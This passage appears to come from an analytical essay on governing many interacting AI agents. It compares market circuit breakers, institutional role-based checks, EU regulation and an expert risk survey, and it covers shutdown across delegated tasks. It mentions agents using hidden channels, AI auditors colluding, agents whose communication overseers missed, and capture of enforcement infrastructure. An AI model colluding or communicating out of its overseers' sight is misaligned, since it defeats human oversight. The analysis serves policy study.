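The paper acknowledges that redundancy is sometimes desirable, and that a broader version would need a way to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem. Similarity is easy to measure but is a poor substitute for value. If two hospitals independently report the same side effect of a drug, the second report closely matches the first but is useful as confirmation. A false report may resemble nothing in the database, so an agent could add it cheaply unless someone verified it first.

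A small tax on every interaction would be simpler. At a tenth of a cent per request, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's queue experiment would have cost $2,400, or about $20 for each job accepted. That would have given the agents a good reason to send fewer. The authors warn that such taxes also have risks, including discouraging the messages agents need to reach an agreement.

### Whether many agents are easier to govern than one

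Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many agents may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because regulators can observe and restrict transactions between agents, while a single AGI's reasoning may be opaque.

A stock exchange can halt trading during a crash before anybody knows whose program caused it. The proposed market would have similar *circuit breakers*, which would work without anybody needing to understand what any agent was thinking. They would first slow down the most active agents or make their transactions more expensive, and in an emergency they would pause everything that wasn't essential.

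However, this compares a carefully designed market with an AGI that has no such controls. People could also put a single AGI in a sandbox, record its actions and require approval for its payments. The market is transparent only if agents don't find hidden channels and overseers have time to follow what they do, so the acknowledged risks of leakage and overloaded human checks count directly against the claim of transparency. The proposal also requires every agent to be individually aligned, so the market would add protection but leave the problem of aligning each agent unsolved.

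OpenAI missed much of its agents' communication even though it controlled both the agents and their environment. An open market in which agents belong to thousands of owners would be harder to monitor.

Competition could also weaken the market's safeguards. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careful owners may lose business to careless ones. The paper proposes safety certificates in the hope that they will let careful owners charge more. It also warns that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could capture the central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. The paper's case for market safeguards is plausible for a small, closed market but has little support for a whole economy.

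### Institutions made of roles

Evans and colleagues rely more on institutions. They compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it can't work for billions of agents. Human societies don't depend on everybody being virtuous. A court works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined duties, whoever fills those positions. They propose an equivalent for AI called *institutional alignment*, in which agents follow the rules of their roles and check each other.

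Cosmos Institute's *of swarms and sand gods* compares relying on one AI system to trusting a supposedly benevolent king. It contrasts this with a company, which doesn't rely only on its employees being good. But it accepts that good institutions still need aligned models.

Evans and colleagues propose that governments use AI systems with values such as transparency and due process to check the AI systems of companies and other branches of government. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI could review a government agency's risk assessments. They warn that without such systems, a financial regulator would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI trading systems that collude.

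Evans and colleagues' proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the roles. A judge's ruling matters because officials will carry it out, and judges may behave well partly because someone can remove them if they are corrupt. If a company ignored the labour department's AI, a person or agency with real power would have to act. Evans and colleagues ask who audits the auditors and answer that power should check power, as in the US constitution, with humans involved throughout, but they don't say who would have final authority.

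Mutual checks also require separate parties. If the company's AI and the labour department's AI ran on the same model, they might overlook the same discrimination or find it easy to collude.

The market proposal has the opposite problem. Its enforcer can revoke an agent's identity and freeze its bond, but whoever captures the enforcer controls the market. A workable arrangement probably needs people with the power to enforce the rules and independent bodies that can remove those people. Both would still have to understand what the agents were doing, and the evidence on human review gives reason to doubt that they could.

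### What regulators and companies assess

A regulator could assess a model, a system built on it, or a population of interacting systems. In the glove example, the harm comes from the bidding between the clinics' assistants, so it could occur even if the model passed every test and each assistant followed its instructions.

The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models and systems. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them and give information to firms that build on them. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. Separate rules apply to systems with sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and include a requirement for human oversight.

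Under these rules, systemic risk is a property of an individual model. A provider could test its model alongside others, but it would be difficult to hold one provider responsible for what many companies' agents do together.

Anthropic's safety policy is harder to classify because its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress depends on what all of the company's agents achieve together, but in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applied it to that one model. As Anderson found, the reports that companies publish with their models contain few tests of groups of agents.

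Regulating populations of agents would require other tools. Tomašev and colleagues suggest insurance priced according to an agent's role and tasks, and "regulatory markets" in which licensed private companies compete to check that agents meet public safety goals. They acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed.

The right unit of oversight also depends on the expected danger. People who fear one dominant system should want regulators to examine developers and their unreleased models, since a decisive lead could emerge before any product is released, while people who expect a patchwork AGI should want regulators to monitor networks. For those who focus on the operator, a safety assessment should also include the operator's workload, because a system that is safe when the operator handles 20 requests an hour may be unsafe at 200.

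### How experts rank multi-agent risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

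The experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and once assuming that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

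"Multi-agent risks" included conflict, collusion and cascading failures, and 109 experts claimed expertise in them. These risks were outside the top five on all three of the main measures:

| Measure | Top five risks |
|---|---|
| Severity under business as usual | Dangerous capabilities; competition between developers or states; weapons and cyberattacks; concentration of power; false information |
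| Share of experts naming it among their three main concerns | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%); concentration of power (23.5%); disinformation and surveillance (22.1%); loss of a shared reality (21.6%); dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |
| Chance of catastrophe above 10% despite precautions | Dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; concentration of power |

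The experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions, so their average estimate for multi-agent risks was between about 5% and 10%.

The ranking is weak evidence about how much attention these risks deserve. Average severity within the top five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The categories also overlap. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, could count as misalignment, a dangerous capability or a multi-agent failure, and the survey ended before it happened. One expert described multi-agent systems as more of a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own. Another worried less about a sudden takeoff by the first AGI than about many coordinated systems afterwards.

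The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record do, and that worried people may be more likely to volunteer. The researchers also didn't ask which precautions would work, so money could still be better spent on a lower-ranked risk if that risk is easier to reduce.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a study in which experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave them at most moderate responsibility for most of those risks. The experts assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The summary concludes that voluntary action by developers isn't enough, because a company that slows down for safety bears the burden while everybody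 shares the benefit. This is also a reason not to rely mainly on operators to catch mistakes, since they can't change how a developer designs a model.

### Measures for every view and measures for only one

Better intent alignment is useful under every view. It would matter most for a dominant system, but it also matters for agents in a market and assistants working for individual operators. Companies should also test models in groups, because even a company that dominated the field would probably run thousands of agents. Outside evaluators with access to several companies' unreleased systems could find out whether one company was pulling ahead and how its agents behaved together.

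Reliable shutdown is similarly useful. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping one agent isn't enough if it has given parts of its work to others. The system has to keep track of every delegated task and needs a safe way to resume if the shutdown was a mistake. In the clinic, stopping the orchestrator would also stop the paying agent, while preserving the record of which orders it had already paid for.

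Other measures depend more heavily on one view:

| Measure | View that supports it | When it would achieve little |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans for one developer gaining a decisive lead | One dominant system | Several developers stay close together |
| Monitoring networks for general capability that no member has | Patchwork AGI | A single model becomes general first |
| Treaties and contracts between the owners of aligned agents | Aligned systems can fail together | One owner controls nearly all the agents |
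| Formal assistance games | An explicit model of the operator | Language models learn what people want well enough from text and feedback |

Limits on concentrated computing power are the hardest to judge, because they would help under one view and could do harm under another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tax on excessive accumulation, which should make it harder for one system to dominate. But the companies in Critch's production web can't slow down because they have too many competitors, and breaking up the largest companies would add more competitors. A government that feared both outcomes might do better to allow a few large developers and inspect them closely.
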